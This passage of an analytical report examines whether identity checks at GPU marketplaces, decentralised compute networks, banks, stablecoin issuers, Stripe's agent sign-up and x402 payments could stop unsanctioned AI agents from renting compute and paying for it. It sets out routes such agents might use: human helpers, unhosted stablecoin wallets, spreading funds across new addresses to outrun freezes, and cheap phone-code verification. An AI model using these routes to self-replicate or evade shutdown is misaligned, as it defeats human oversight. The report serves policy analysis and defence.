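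Not every marketplace checks hosts more strictly than renters. The *Terms of Service* of MicroDC, a small marketplace, require both to upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. A marketplace can evidently demand this of renters, but it probably loses some of them to competitors that don't, which may be why the practice isn't more common.

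The host, which owns the hardware, is the best-identified party in the transaction. It doesn't deal with the renter, because the platform handles customers and billing, and the platform may have only an email address and a payment record for the renter. A host that notices something odd about a program on its machine, such as an AI agent, can report it but probably can't say who is behind it.

Runpod limits a new account to spending $80 an hour, and the limit rises automatically with the account's history, or sooner if support staff agree. The model cited by Qu and colleagues cost about a dollar an hour to run, so a new account could run about 80 copies of it. The number falls quickly for larger models. According to Runpod's *3,200 Gbps Infiniband GPU Clusters*, anyone can run a cluster of up to 16 GPUs on demand, enough for two copies of a model that needs eight. A 64-GPU cluster requires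 a higher spending limit, and customers who want thousands of GPUs must talk to Runpod's staff and reserve them for at least three months.

Customers making large purchases therefore have to talk to a salesperson, even at Runpod, which is relaxed about small ones. This isn't an identity check, and an agent may be able to handle the emails, but somebody at Runpod has a reason to find out who the customer is before committing that much hardware.

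Runpod also forbids a customer whose account it has closed or suspended from opening another, according to ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. In principle, this excludes the customer permanently, but Runpod can enforce it only if it recognises them when they return. That depends on the identity check at sign-up, because a new email address and a different card do little to identify a returning customer.

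### Renting from a decentralised network

A decentralised compute network works like a marketplace but records its deals on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company keeps. On Akash, one of the better documented networks, a renter posts an order describing the machine they want, and hosts, which Akash calls providers, bid for the job. Accepting a bid creates a lease. The renter puts money in escrow, which the network holds and pays out as the machine runs, and the lease ends if the money runs out.

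A crypto wallet identifies the renter, and its keys sign the order and prove control of the lease. The network doesn't require a name, and *The Agent Economy* recommends a similar arrangement for agents.

The payer doesn't have to be the user either. Akash's own *2025 Year in Review*, by Javed, describes an upgrade that lets several parties pay into the escrow for one machine without controlling what it does. It gives grants and company purchasing as examples, and also mentions automated funding for agents. Investigators who traced the money might therefore find a sponsor who didn't know what the machine was doing.

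Most people don't want to look after cryptographic keys, so Akash also has a website that manages them. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* explains that developers have been able to sign in with a GitHub or Google account since October 2025. Customers can also pay by card and leave the wallet to Akash. For them, renting from Akash is much like renting from an ordinary cloud company, and the identity check consists of having an online account and whatever the bank checked when it issued the card.

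Akash has tightened the checks on this route. Its free trial used to give $10 of credit without any sign-up. In September 2025 it raised the credit to $100 but started asking for a credit card, which it doesn't charge. It also began closing trial deployments after 24 hours. Javed says the card is meant to filter out people who aren't serious, so the reason was commercial, as it is at the big clouds.

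Removing an agent from Akash would be harder than removing one from AWS, but not impossible. Akash's tools let a provider see what is running on its machines and end a "problem" lease. But the agent could then post a new order, and other providers would be free to bid on it. When a spam attack hit the network in March 2025, the core team and the validators (the operators who confirm transactions) responded within hours by changing transaction fees. The new fees made spam less attractive but applied to everyone, whereas an ordinary cloud company could have closed the spammers' accounts.

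### How much compute is behind the weak checks

Decentralised networks have far fewer machines than AWS. If they had as many, strict checks at AWS would achieve little. Figures for Akash's size range from a few hundred GPUs to more than a thousand, and Javed gives "1,000+ GPUs deployed across the network" for 2025, with 60 percent of capacity in use on average. Even if all those GPUs were as powerful as an H100, Akash would have about one six-hundredth of the computing power that Chinese companies alone may be renting, according to reports that IAPS cites.

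Akash's GPUs are almost certainly not that powerful. Its customers spent about $3.15 million in 2025. If 1,000 GPUs were busy 60 percent of the time all year, customers paid about 60 cents per GPU-hour, or less if some of the money went on ordinary servers. That price suggests many of the cards were older or consumer-grade. The network may also have had fewer than 1,000 GPUs for much of the year.

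Akash's customers spent $3.15 million in total, enough to keep about 360 copies of a model running for a year at a dollar an hour each. If each copy needed eight GPUs, the whole network could hold about 125, with no room for anyone else. Either number would be alarming if the agents were dangerous, but both are far short of millions.

An agent might not find a chip to rent on Akash at all. The research firm SemiAnalysis tried to rent from the network for its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they asked for one H200, a data-centre chip, but couldn't get access to any H100 or H200. They then tried consumer cards, including the 4090, a high-end gaming card, and gave up after a few hours without a single bid for it. They rate the network as underperforming, refer to its "supposed" 64 active providers and call it basically not ready for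 any workloads.

This was one team's attempt, and another team might have had more success on a different day. But many requests seem to end without a lease, judging by Akash's own figures. Customers created 3.1 million deployments in 2025, more than five times as many as in 2024, but new leases rose by only 2 percent, to about 126,000. That is one lease for every 25 deployments, compared with roughly one for every four or five the year before.

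Javed reads the surge in deployments as a sign that AI agents are renting machines for short tasks, but the number of leases hardly moved, and an agent would need a lease for even a short task. The spam attack may account for some of the extra deployments, and others may have been requests that no provider wanted. A renter who faces no identity check can still fail to get a machine, and a shortage of good hardware may limit agents on Akash more than any check would.

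Other networks claim to be much larger than Akash. Its competitor io.net, for example, has claimed 300,000 GPUs. That figure is best treated as marketing until someone shows how many of those GPUs are online, what kind they are and whether customers can rent them. The gap between what Akash listed and what Nanos and colleagues could get is a good reason to be cautious about any count of registered machines.

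GPU marketplaces probably matter more than decentralised networks. Vast.ai advertises more than 120,000 users and "hundreds of hosts", and the largest marketplaces can have over 10,000 listings at a time. A listing can be a whole machine or part of one, so the number of GPUs is unclear, but it is probably considerably more than Akash has. Runpod offers reserved clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs to customers who go through its staff. An agent that needs a handful of GPUs could probably find them on these marketplaces. One that needs tens of thousands would have to deal with sellers who have a commercial reason to know their customers, or spread its purchases over many accounts, each of which needs its own way to pay.

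## What checks stand between an agent and a way to pay?

Financial firms mostly check identity when someone opens an account or swaps crypto for ordinary money. An agent that keeps its money in a bank account therefore needs a person or company that the bank has identified. But an agent that earns stablecoins, holds them in an unhosted wallet and pays sellers with them may never deal with a financial firm that is required to identify it. New rules in the United States and the European Union would tighten financial firms' identity checks, but neither set of rules would cover payments from one unhosted wallet to another.

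### From earning to spending

Suppose an agent earns $200 a week, about as much as the blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues cite, and tries to spend it on a server.

An agent that sells to customers who pay by card needs a payment processor, a company that charges the customers and passes the money on. The processor may have to refund customers if the seller cheats them, so it usually asks for the seller's legal name, tax number and bank account before it pays anything out. It seldom needs to know more about the customers than whether their cards work, so an agent may find it harder to sell than to buy.

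The processor sends the money to a bank, which has identified the account holder, and the agent spends it with a card linked to the account. One human helper can meet the requirements at all three steps. If the helper opens the bank account, the same name and tax number will probably satisfy the processor, and the card comes with the account.

Shops sell some prepaid cards, such as fixed-value gift cards, without identifying the buyer, but issuers usually want a name before they let a customer reload a card. Gift cards are a poor way to fund a growing population of agents, because the money runs out and the cards can't receive earnings. Sellers can also refuse prepaid cards, as Microsoft does on Azure.

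If an agent's customers pay in stablecoins, the agent only has to give them a wallet address, which it can create itself. It can then pay any seller who accepts the same coin. It needs a crypto exchange, a company that swaps crypto for ordinary money, only if its suppliers don't accept the kind of money its customers pay with.

| Point on the route | Who has to prove their identity | What the check misses |
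|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The account holder | Who uses the account later |
| Debit or credit card | The cardholder, to the bank | Whether the cardholder is the one paying |
| Prepaid card | Depends on the card; often nobody for a small gift card | Who spends the money |
| Payment processor | The seller | The buyer |
| Crypto exchange | The exchange's customer | What happens once the coins leave the exchange |
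| Stablecoin issuer | Customers who deal with the issuer directly | Everyone else who holds or spends the coin |
| Unhosted wallet | Nobody | Everything, unless a company is at the other end |

### What American financial firms have to find out

The Bank Secrecy Act, the common name for the main US anti-money-laundering laws, requires banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures brokers to have a customer identification program (CIP). A firm must verify each new customer's identity as far as reasonable and practicable, keep records of how it did so, and check the customer against any lists of suspected terrorists that the government designates for the purpose. The government hasn't designated any yet, though firms screen customers against sanctions lists under other laws.

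The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury bureau, has proposed extending the requirement to stablecoin issuers. Its proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), closely follows the existing rules and explains what a customer identification program contains.

Before opening an account, the firm collects a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. A company gives the date it was formed instead of a date of birth. The address must be physical, so a post office box or a virtual office isn't enough, although a person with no address may give that of a relative or another contact. The identification number would be the hardest of these for an agent to supply. For Americans it is a taxpayer number, and for foreigners it can be the number of a passport or another government document with a photograph.

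The firm must collect this information before opening the account but can verify it within a "reasonable" time afterwards. Each firm decides what customers may do in the meantime and when to close an account that it can't verify. As with the Commerce Department's draft for cloud providers, an agent using invented details might get some use out of an account before the check failed. A bank has good reason to limit that use, since it could lose money within minutes.

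The firm can verify a person with documents, such as an unexpired driving licence or passport. It can instead compare the person's details with a credit agency's files or a public database, or ask another financial institution. Comparing records confirms that the details belong to someone, but not that the applicant is that person.

Companies can prove they exist with articles of incorporation or a business licence. The proposed program would look at the people who control the account only if the issuer couldn't verify the company itself. A separate rule makes banks ask about a company's beneficial owners, but the government has removed one way to check the answers. FinCEN exempted US companies from reporting their owners to it in an interim rule in March 2025, followed by a final rule in August 2026. It also plans to delete the reports it already has. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys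 General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn both rules. If they lose, an agent operating through a helper's shell company will remain a little harder to trace.

Crypto exchanges and stablecoin issuers have generally come under a looser set of rules, those for money transmitters. FinCEN notes that money transmitters don't need a customer identification program (CIP), although their anti-money-laundering programs must include procedures for verifying customers. They also have to collect identifying information on transfers of more than $3,000, and sometimes verify it. That threshold is high for a small agent, since $3,000 would run one copy of a model for about four months at a dollar an hour. But the large exchanges generally ask for identity documents before letting a customer trade at all.

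### The proposal for stablecoin issuers

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, creates a federal framework for "payment stablecoins" and requires their issuers to have an effective CIP. FinCEN and four banking regulators published a joint proposal to implement this requirement on 22 June 2026. The proposal's effect on agents would depend almost entirely on how it defines an account.

The proposal defines an account as a "formal relationship" in which an issuer provides services to a customer, such as selling coins, redeeming them for dollars or keeping them safe. Owning or controlling a coin would not by itself create an account, nor would a transfer that involves the issuer only through its smart contract, the program on a blockchain that records who holds how many coins. People who only hold, receive or spend the coin would therefore not have to identify themselves to the issuer.

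An agent could buy a coin from someone other than the issuer and pay for a server with it without falling under the rule. If it asked the issuer to redeem the coin for dollars, that could create an account, and the issuer would then have to identify whoever made the request.

The agencies drew the line there because a smart contract doesn't collect the information needed to verify anyone, and counting every transfer as a customer relationship would oblige issuers to identify users all over the world. They thought this would be "nearly impossible" for issuers and could cripple the industry. But they asked the public whether any part of the requirement should extend to these transfers. The Blockchain Association, which as an industry group was unlikely to ask for a broader requirement, endorsed the core approach in its reply (Faridi, 2026, *Blockchain Association Supports Federal Agencies’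 Proposed CIP Rules For Stablecoin Issuers*).

The rule covers an issuer's direct customers, which for many issuers are a small number of large companies, such as exchanges, that then sell the coins to the public. The proposal also leaves federally regulated financial institutions out of its definition of a customer. Its main effect on an agent would be to block redemption with the issuer, which many issuers don't offer ordinary holders anyway.

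One provision in the definition of a customer might fit an agent. When someone opens an account for an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, the person who opens it is the customer. An agent would presumably also need a person to open an account for it, using their own name and documents.

The rule does not seem to be final yet. Comments closed on 21 August 2026, and the law firm Troutman expects a final rule in 2027. Issuers would then have 12 months to comply, so the requirement may not apply until 2028. FinCEN estimates that it would cover about 50 issuers at first.

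Other parts of the stablecoin framework are further along than its anti-money-laundering rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a final rule in October 2026 on matters such as issuers' reserves and redemption. That rule takes effect on 18 January 2027, together with the GENIUS Act itself. According to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026), it leaves anti-money-laundering duties to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury.

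A companion proposal covers issuers' wider anti-money-laundering programs and sanctions compliance. FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office published it on 8 April, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), and the consultancy BDO expects a final version to be in effect by 18 January. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* that the Treasury also proposed in August to extend liability under the Act to exchanges. That could affect which coins American exchanges will sell, but an agent would not need an exchange's permission to spend coins already in its own wallet.

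### Unhosted wallets in American and European law

On 5 October 2026, FinCEN, a US financial regulator, withdrew two proposals as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN, 2026). One would have made financial institutions keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions involving unhosted wallets. The other was aimed at mixers, services that pool many people's crypto to hide where it came from. In November, FinCEN also dropped a 2020 plan that would have significantly lowered the threshold for collecting identifying information on cross-border transfers and applied it to crypto, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

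None of these plans would have put an identity check on a payment between two unhosted wallets, because no financial institution is involved to carry it out. They would have revealed more about transfers between such wallets and regulated companies. Without them, an agent that received coins from an exchange customer would be somewhat harder to connect to that customer.

The European Union's rules are stricter for companies but have much the same limit. From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will bar regulated crypto firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that let customers obscure their transactions, for example with coins designed for privacy. An agent will need an identity to open an account at a European exchange, however little money it has.

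The new EU regulation may change less than it seems to. Companies in the EU that exchange crypto or hold it for customers already have to identify those customers and verify who they are, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering. The regulation applies directly in every member state, so it should leave less room for national differences.

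It doesn't stop anyone from creating an unhosted wallet or using one to pay someone else's. Its duties fall on companies, and it doesn't cover a firm that only makes wallet software and has no access to users' coins. An exchange does have to assess the risks when a customer sends coins to an unhosted wallet or receives them from one. Two agents that paid each other from their own unhosted wallets wouldn't deal with an exchange, even if they ran in Paris.

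### What FATF found

In a March 2026 study of unhosted wallets, FATF concluded that transfers between them are "a key vulnerability in the stablecoin ecosystem". Governments in its working groups supplied 29 case studies and 25 submissions on regulation and ways to reduce the risks. FATF also surveyed stablecoin issuers and companies that analyse blockchains, and held a follow-up online meeting with some of them.

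The case studies cover only detected crimes, so they can't show how common such transfers are or how many go undetected. The conclusion doesn't depend much on those numbers, though, because anti-money-laundering rules rely on companies to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and no company has that job when two people pay each other directly. FATF's standards mostly don't cover such payments because they place duties on intermediaries, not individuals.

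FATF makes more cautious claims about direct purchases, which matter most for an agent. It says that criminals have bought prohibited goods with stablecoins without first converting them to ordinary money, and cites an assessment that North Korean entities used the stablecoin Tether in deals for military equipment and copper. But it warns that data on how widely people use stablecoins to buy goods and services remain limited. An earlier attempt to measure payments between unhosted wallets produced no definitive figure because the data varied too much between companies.

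It is therefore hard to say how much an agent could buy without cashing out. This probably depends more on a few markets than on the whole economy. A drug trafficker eventually wants a house or a car, and usually has to change crypto into ordinary money to buy one, which gives exchanges and police a chance to catch him. An agent needs compute, and some GPU marketplaces and decentralised networks accept crypto for it. If the agent can also earn crypto, it can avoid the conversion that much of the enforcement relies on.

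Earning crypto may be the harder part. Most customers for blog posts or software pay in ordinary money and have little reason to set up a wallet to suit an anonymous supplier. The European Systemic Risk Board, in an analysis cited by FATF, questions how much people use stablecoins for payments and suggests that most demand comes from trading in other crypto. An agent that insisted on stablecoins would have fewer customers, which might limit its growth more than any identity rule does. Services that let agents charge small automatic fees could change that.

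An exchange can also detect problems that it missed at sign-up. In one of FATF's cases, an Indian exchange noticed a group of customers who received stablecoins, sold them immediately, withdrew the rupees and did nothing else. Several had logged in from the same device or internet address. Their phones were off or unreachable, but the exchange got through to 21 of them by message. Those 21 were in Southeast Asia, and India's financial intelligence unit found that Indians working in scam centres there were using a payment service to send their wages home.

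Copies of an agent that cashed out through several helpers' accounts could leave a similar pattern, especially if they all ran the same software on a few machines. The exchange would only have to find the accounts odd enough to start calling people, even if it didn't know that AI was involved. An agent might be able to answer the phone convincingly, but it would have to impersonate the supposed owner of each account.

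### Freezing coins after payment

Issuers can also freeze a stablecoin long after issuing it. A typical stablecoin's smart contract lets the issuer block a particular wallet address from using the coin, and some issuers can "burn" coins, which removes them from circulation. The issuer doesn't need the wallet's keys or its owner's name, so freezing works just as well on someone who has never passed an identity check.

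The GENIUS Act requires permitted stablecoin issuers to have the technology to carry out lawful orders of this kind. FinCEN says its narrow definition of an account is not meant to apply to that duty, so an unhosted wallet can be frozen even if it falls outside the identification rules. This gives the authorities some power over an agent that pays only in stablecoins.

A freeze could do a lot of damage to an agent that keeps its money in one place. If 50 copies drew on the same wallet and the issuer froze it, each copy on a prepaid service such as Runpod or Akash could run only until its prepaid time ran out, unless the agent earned or borrowed money elsewhere first. A freeze is similar to closing a shared cloud account, but it affects copies at every provider the wallet pays.

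Someone first has to find the wallet and connect it with the agent. Public blockchains help because they show every payment, including all transactions in the issuer's coin. If investigators know a compute seller's address, they can see which wallets pay it and ask the seller what machines those payments are for. But the payments do not include names, and a wallet that spends a few dollars a day on a server looks much like any other small customer's.

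Authorities have mostly pursued much larger sums. In June 2025, the US government went to court to take more than $225 million in stablecoins allegedly linked to investment fraud. An agent whose copies each spend $168 a week would be a much less obvious target, unless investigators were looking for it because of something else it had done.

Anyone can also create new wallet addresses for free and abandon old ones. After stealing nearly $1.46 billion in crypto in February 2025, North Korean hackers moved the money through more than 125,000 wallets, according to FATF. An agent could divide its money too, and it would have much less to move. The issuer would then have to freeze wallets about as fast as the agent filled new ones. Qu and colleagues describe the same race between starting copies and taking them down. Software could help the issuer keep up, but the issuer would also have to avoid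 freezing innocent customers' money.

Issuers cannot freeze every coin. When a stablecoin moves to another blockchain, it may circulate there as a "wrapped" coin, a substitute created by someone else, which the original issuer may not be able to freeze. A few stablecoins have no freeze function, and FATF suggests that freezes of Iranian-linked Tether in mid-2025 may encourage sanctioned users to switch to one of these. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but its changing price makes it a less convenient way to save for server bills.

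These alternatives are small compared with the main stablecoins. Coins backed by ordinary currencies, which usually have a central issuer, made up 95 percent of the $316 billion stablecoin market in October 2025. Sellers are more likely to accept these coins, and they are easier to exchange. But even a few percent of that market is far more money than thousands of small agents would need, so the size of the alternatives is unlikely to stop an agent from using them, though the difficulty of finding a compute seller who accepts them might.

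A stricter smart contract could let only approved addresses use the coin. FATF lists this "allow-listing" among the controls that governments could require where appropriate. If approval required an identity check, people using unhosted wallets would face the sign-up check they now avoid, and an agent could no longer get around a freeze by creating another address. But the issuer would have to approve everyone who wanted to use the coin, which is very close to the worldwide duty that the American agencies called nearly impossible.

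## Do services built for AI agents remove the checks or move them?

Services built for AI agents mostly move the checks. Since April 2026, an AI agent has been able to open accounts at a growing number of software companies without filling in their forms, because the payment company Stripe vouches for the agent's user. Stripe still needs to know who that user is. A payment system called x402 doesn't require the buyer's name, so a program with stablecoins in a wallet can buy from a website it has never dealt with. But little money has moved through x402 so far, and much of that seems to be people paying themselves.

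### Opening accounts through Stripe

An agent that has written a program often needs a person to sign up with a hosting company before the program can go online. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol, designed with Stripe, that lets the agent sign up instead. The agent can open a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and put a working site on it. Stripe offers this through its Stripe Projects service. The protocol consists of discovery, authorisation and payment.

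The agent finds services through a catalogue. It requests a machine-readable list and picks the services that suit the user's request.

Authorisation relies on the user having already signed in to Stripe. Stripe attests to the user's identity, and if Cloudflare has no account under the user's email address, it creates one and issues credentials for the agent to use. If the user already has an account, they must approve the connection.

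Stripe gives Cloudflare a token to bill the user, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with each provider, though Kernel, another provider, says the default is often $50.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge the agent's code. If a browser window opens for the sign-in, Stripe instructs the agent to wait until the user has finished. But Stripe's tool has a setting that accepts providers' terms without a prompt, so that step doesn't always need a person.

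An agent with no human helper would have trouble signing in, much as it would at an ordinary cloud company. An agent with a helper would need that person for a few minutes at the start and hardly at all afterward.

### One check for many providers

A customer who wants ten services normally signs up ten times and may have to enter codes and card details each time. With Stripe Projects, the customer enters a card once, and the link to each provider lasts until the customer removes it. The catalogue had 49 providers in June 2026 (Banna, *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*) and now has more than 60. A provider handles the initial account request without any browser step (Mestci, 2026, *Stripe*). An agent spreading across providers therefore faces much of the sign-up delay only once, rather than at each provider.

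How much the providers learn depends on how well Stripe knows the user. Stripe is testing a version that lets other platforms open accounts for their own users. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* says the company might require the account owner's legal name, date of birth and a code sent by email, depending on the country and type of account. It warns platforms that a contact email alone does not establish who the owner is. These checks go beyond confirming an email address, but Stripe's examples don't include a selfie or an identity document, and the checks may be no stricter than an ordinary sign-up at AWS.

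Cloudflare says that "any platform with signed-in users" can vouch in the way Stripe does, and gives a coding tool as an example. Some platforms know their users' legal names, while others know only an email address. If Cloudflare accepted both kinds, an agent turned away by a stricter platform could try one with looser checks, and Cloudflare's check would be only as good as that of the weakest platform it accepted.

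That list is not open to everyone yet. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, and in November 2026 Stripe's version for platforms was still a private preview for approved companies. A provider could presumably also drop a platform that kept sending it fraudsters. But approving a platform is different from checking its users, and careful approval will get harder as the number of platforms grows.

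For eligible accounts, Stripe already lets a platform sign users in itself, which removes Stripe's own login and the phone code that goes with it. The rules on collecting identity details still apply. Providers can ask for more, and Stripe warns that some may require "verified KYC information", though the example it gives is only a verified email address.

The spending cap is also looser than it looks, because Stripe applies it to each provider separately. A customer who used 60 providers at $100 each could spend $6,000 a month. If running one copy of a model costs a dollar an hour, $100 would pay for one copy for about four days, and $6,000 would pay for eight copies all month. The customer can also raise the cap. It protects people from an agent that overspends by mistake, but protects much less against an agent that controls the account.

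The catalogue mostly offers hosting, databases and access to AI models rather than rented GPUs. An agent that sends its requests to a hosted model could get most of what it needs there, but one that runs on its own weights would still have to find a GPU seller. The biggest clouds also remained outside this arrangement. InfoQ noted in May 2026 that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud still required a human to create the account.

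### Accounts with nobody attached

In June 2026 Cloudflare introduced temporary accounts that let an AI agent put a program online without signing up, as Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*. Cloudflare deletes the account after 60 minutes unless a person claims it by signing in or creating an ordinary account. To discourage abuse, Cloudflare limits how fast anyone can create these accounts and makes the agent's machine do some computing work before it gets one, according to *Temporary Cloudflare accounts*.

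An unsanctioned agent would gain little directly from the Cloudflare account, because it runs small web programs, not large models. Cloudflare's reason for offering it is more worrying. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that an agent stuck at a sign-up page "may choose to deploy elsewhere". Providers now compete for agents' business, and every extra check at sign-up could drive some of it away.

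WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, lets each service choose how much identification to require from agents. Under WorkOS's *auth.md*, a protocol launched in May, the company that runs an agent can vouch for the agent's user. If it can't, the service can use a one-time code instead. The service may also allow anonymous registration. WorkOS's *Agent Registration* describes how the agent then gets an identity with no user attached, which the agent can link to a person later. The service can revoke any of these credentials, but it would have no name to look up for an anonymous agent.

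### Paying without an account

x402 takes its name from a web status code, 402 or "Payment Required". According to Visa, engineers set the code aside in 1997 for a day when paying for web pages would be routine, but card fees made such small payments uneconomic. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, and Cloudflare revived the idea in May 2025 with stablecoins, usually USDC. The buyer needs a crypto wallet but no account with the seller.

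Suppose an agent wants to buy a piece of data that costs one cent. No step of the purchase requires the buyer's name. The agent requests the data, and the seller's server replies with the price, the address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts. The agent signs a payment with its wallet's key and sends the request again with the payment attached. The server usually relies on a "facilitator", a company that handles the blockchain side. In Coinbase's description, the facilitator confirms that the payment is valid, the server prepares the data, the facilitator settles the payment on the blockchain, and the server delivers the data.

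If anyone screens the payment, it is probably the facilitator. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk wallet addresses. This can block payments involving a known criminal's wallet, but it doesn't identify who owns a wallet that hasn't been flagged.

Sellers can also use another facilitator or none. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 facilitators on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments. The largest relayed about 64 percent of those payments, so more than a third went through companies that may screen differently. Wallet software can add its own check, such as the one described in Privy's *x402 sanctions screening*, but each app's developer has to set it up, and it too screens for sanctioned addresses rather than names.

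Stripe and a company called Tempo built a rival system, the Machine Payments Protocol. According to *Dune Digest 051* (Armani, 2026), an agent can pay by card or in stablecoins, and can authorise a spending limit once and then make many small payments. Visa reports that the protocol settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks, in spring 2026.

### How much money moves through x402

Published totals for x402 differ almost threefold, partly because they cover different periods and partly because only some exclude test payments and self-dealing.

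| Source | Period | Payments | Value | Adjusted for tests and self-dealing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Yes |
| Armani | Launch to March 2026 | About 144 million | About $35 million | No |
| Coinbase, for its own facilitator on Base and Solana | Not stated | More than 100 million | $28 million | Apparently not |
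| Ling and colleagues, for Base only | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | No |

Visa's total is less than half of Armani's, even though it ends a month later. Ling and colleagues explain that services can create such gaps by paying themselves. This costs almost nothing because facilitators cover the blockchain fees, and public rankings reward services with many transactions. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. Activity fell sharply when the dominant facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026.

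Ling and colleagues traced the source and destination of the money to find out how much of the payment activity was real. They classed 21 percent of the payments, which made up 54 percent of the value, as fictitious because a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets, which could be self-dealing or a company's internal bookkeeping.

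That leaves at most $20.3 million of genuine trade between independent parties. They could show only about $188,000 reaching a service in x402's main catalogue from a buyer with no visible link to it. Visa's $15.0 million falls between these two figures, though it covers a different period and more blockchains.

They can't narrow the range much, because the blockchain doesn't show who controls a wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way. Anyone searching these records for unsanctioned agents would have the same trouble.

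Whatever the exact figure, the market is small. Visa's total is nearly five times what Akash's customers spent in 2025. At a dollar an hour per copy, Visa's total would have paid to run about 1,700 copies of a model for a year. The $188,000 would have paid for 28 copies over the 280 days that Ling and colleagues studied. In March 2026 Armani put daily volume at $30,000 to $50,000 before any adjustment, down from a peak of more than $800,000 that Dune reported in autumn 2025.

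An agent would also find it hard to support itself by selling through x402. The 25,163 offers in the catalogue on Base led to only 811 payees, and 249 of those had ever earned as much as $10. Among payees that had received any payment, the median lifetime income was $3.96. An agent that made $200 a week, like the blog-writing one, would earn far more than nearly all of them. So agents don't yet have many paying customers on x402, though that could change quickly if ordinary businesses start buying through it.

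### Easier to trace, and easier to automate

Delegated identity may well help the authorities. When a person signs up separately with ten providers, each has its own partial record, and nobody can easily connect them. With Stripe Projects, one account links them all. Banna describes a feature that shows a user's spending across every provider in one place, so Stripe evidently has the records. An investigator who found a harmful agent at one provider could ask Stripe where else the same account had bought services.

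Shutting the agent down would take more work. Mestci points out that the account at each provider belongs to the user, not Stripe. Stripe warns that unlinking a provider doesn't remove what is running there or guarantee that old credentials stop working. Each provider would have to act separately, although paid services would presumably be disrupted once Stripe stopped the payments.

The records might also identify the wrong person. A coding agent may already be working inside its user's signed-in Stripe account. If it began opening accounts for its own purposes, every record would name the user, who knew nothing about it. The user might notice the charges and stop them. But Visa says it isn't clear who should be responsible for such a purchase: the user, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model or the merchant.

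Some companies are trying to attach better evidence of identity and authority to payments. AP2, a protocol for agents' purchases, is meant to let sellers confirm that an agent has authority to buy. In October 2026 Circle, which issues USDC, and the identity company Proof said they would demonstrate identity and payment protocols working together, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026). If many sellers required such evidence, an agent with only a wallet could buy from fewer of them, but a seller charging one cent for data has little reason to require it.

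The case against these services is that they remove manual steps that slowed agents down, even if nobody designed the steps for that. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the usual sign-up as "a wall built for humans" and a "hard stop" for an agent working in the background. They see this as a defect, which it is for developers, but it also put an obstacle in front of unsanctioned agents at every provider.

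Automation is also becoming too common to arouse suspicion. According to Banna, agents make 70 percent of the requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool. Microsoft still tries to block bots at sign-up, but a provider that welcomes bots has to judge them by what they do or by who vouches for them.

The gain in speed probably outweighs the risk of being traced for an agent with a willing helper, at least until somebody has a reason to investigate. Stripe's sign-in is still an obstacle for an agent without a helper, and one good check there could protect many small providers that would otherwise have asked for no more than an email address. But an agent that passed that check with a false identity would have access to all of those providers.

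## How well do the checks hold against false identities?

Getting past a phone code costs a few cents in many countries. Document checks vary enormously in how well they catch fakes. When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven systems in 2025, five accepted too many fakes to meet its threshold. Software that compares a selfie with the photo on a document did much better, but it only checks whether the faces match. Far less is known about how AI agents fare against any of these checks, and an agent that has a willing human helper or runs on a stolen machine doesn't need to fool them.

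### The price of a phone code

An informal industry uses thousands of SIM cards to receive sign-up codes for people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks the industry's prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index covers more than 500 platforms in every country, including social networks, shops and crypto exchanges. The researchers identified 17 sellers, kept the ten with the most traffic, and use four of those at any one time to calculate prices. They also record how many verifications each seller has in stock.

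*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, uses data from the year to July 2025. The table compares average prices with the cost of running a model at a dollar an hour.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Running time the same money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | Nearly 5 hours |
| Australia | $3.24 | About 3 hours 15 minutes |
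| United States | $0.26 | 16 minutes |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 6 minutes |
| Russia | $0.08 | 5 minutes |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. A Japanese verification costs about 19 times as much as an American one. That could make spam unprofitable when each account earns only a few cents, but it would hardly deter an AI agent that rents graphics processors, because the agent would spend more than the Japanese price on an afternoon of computing.

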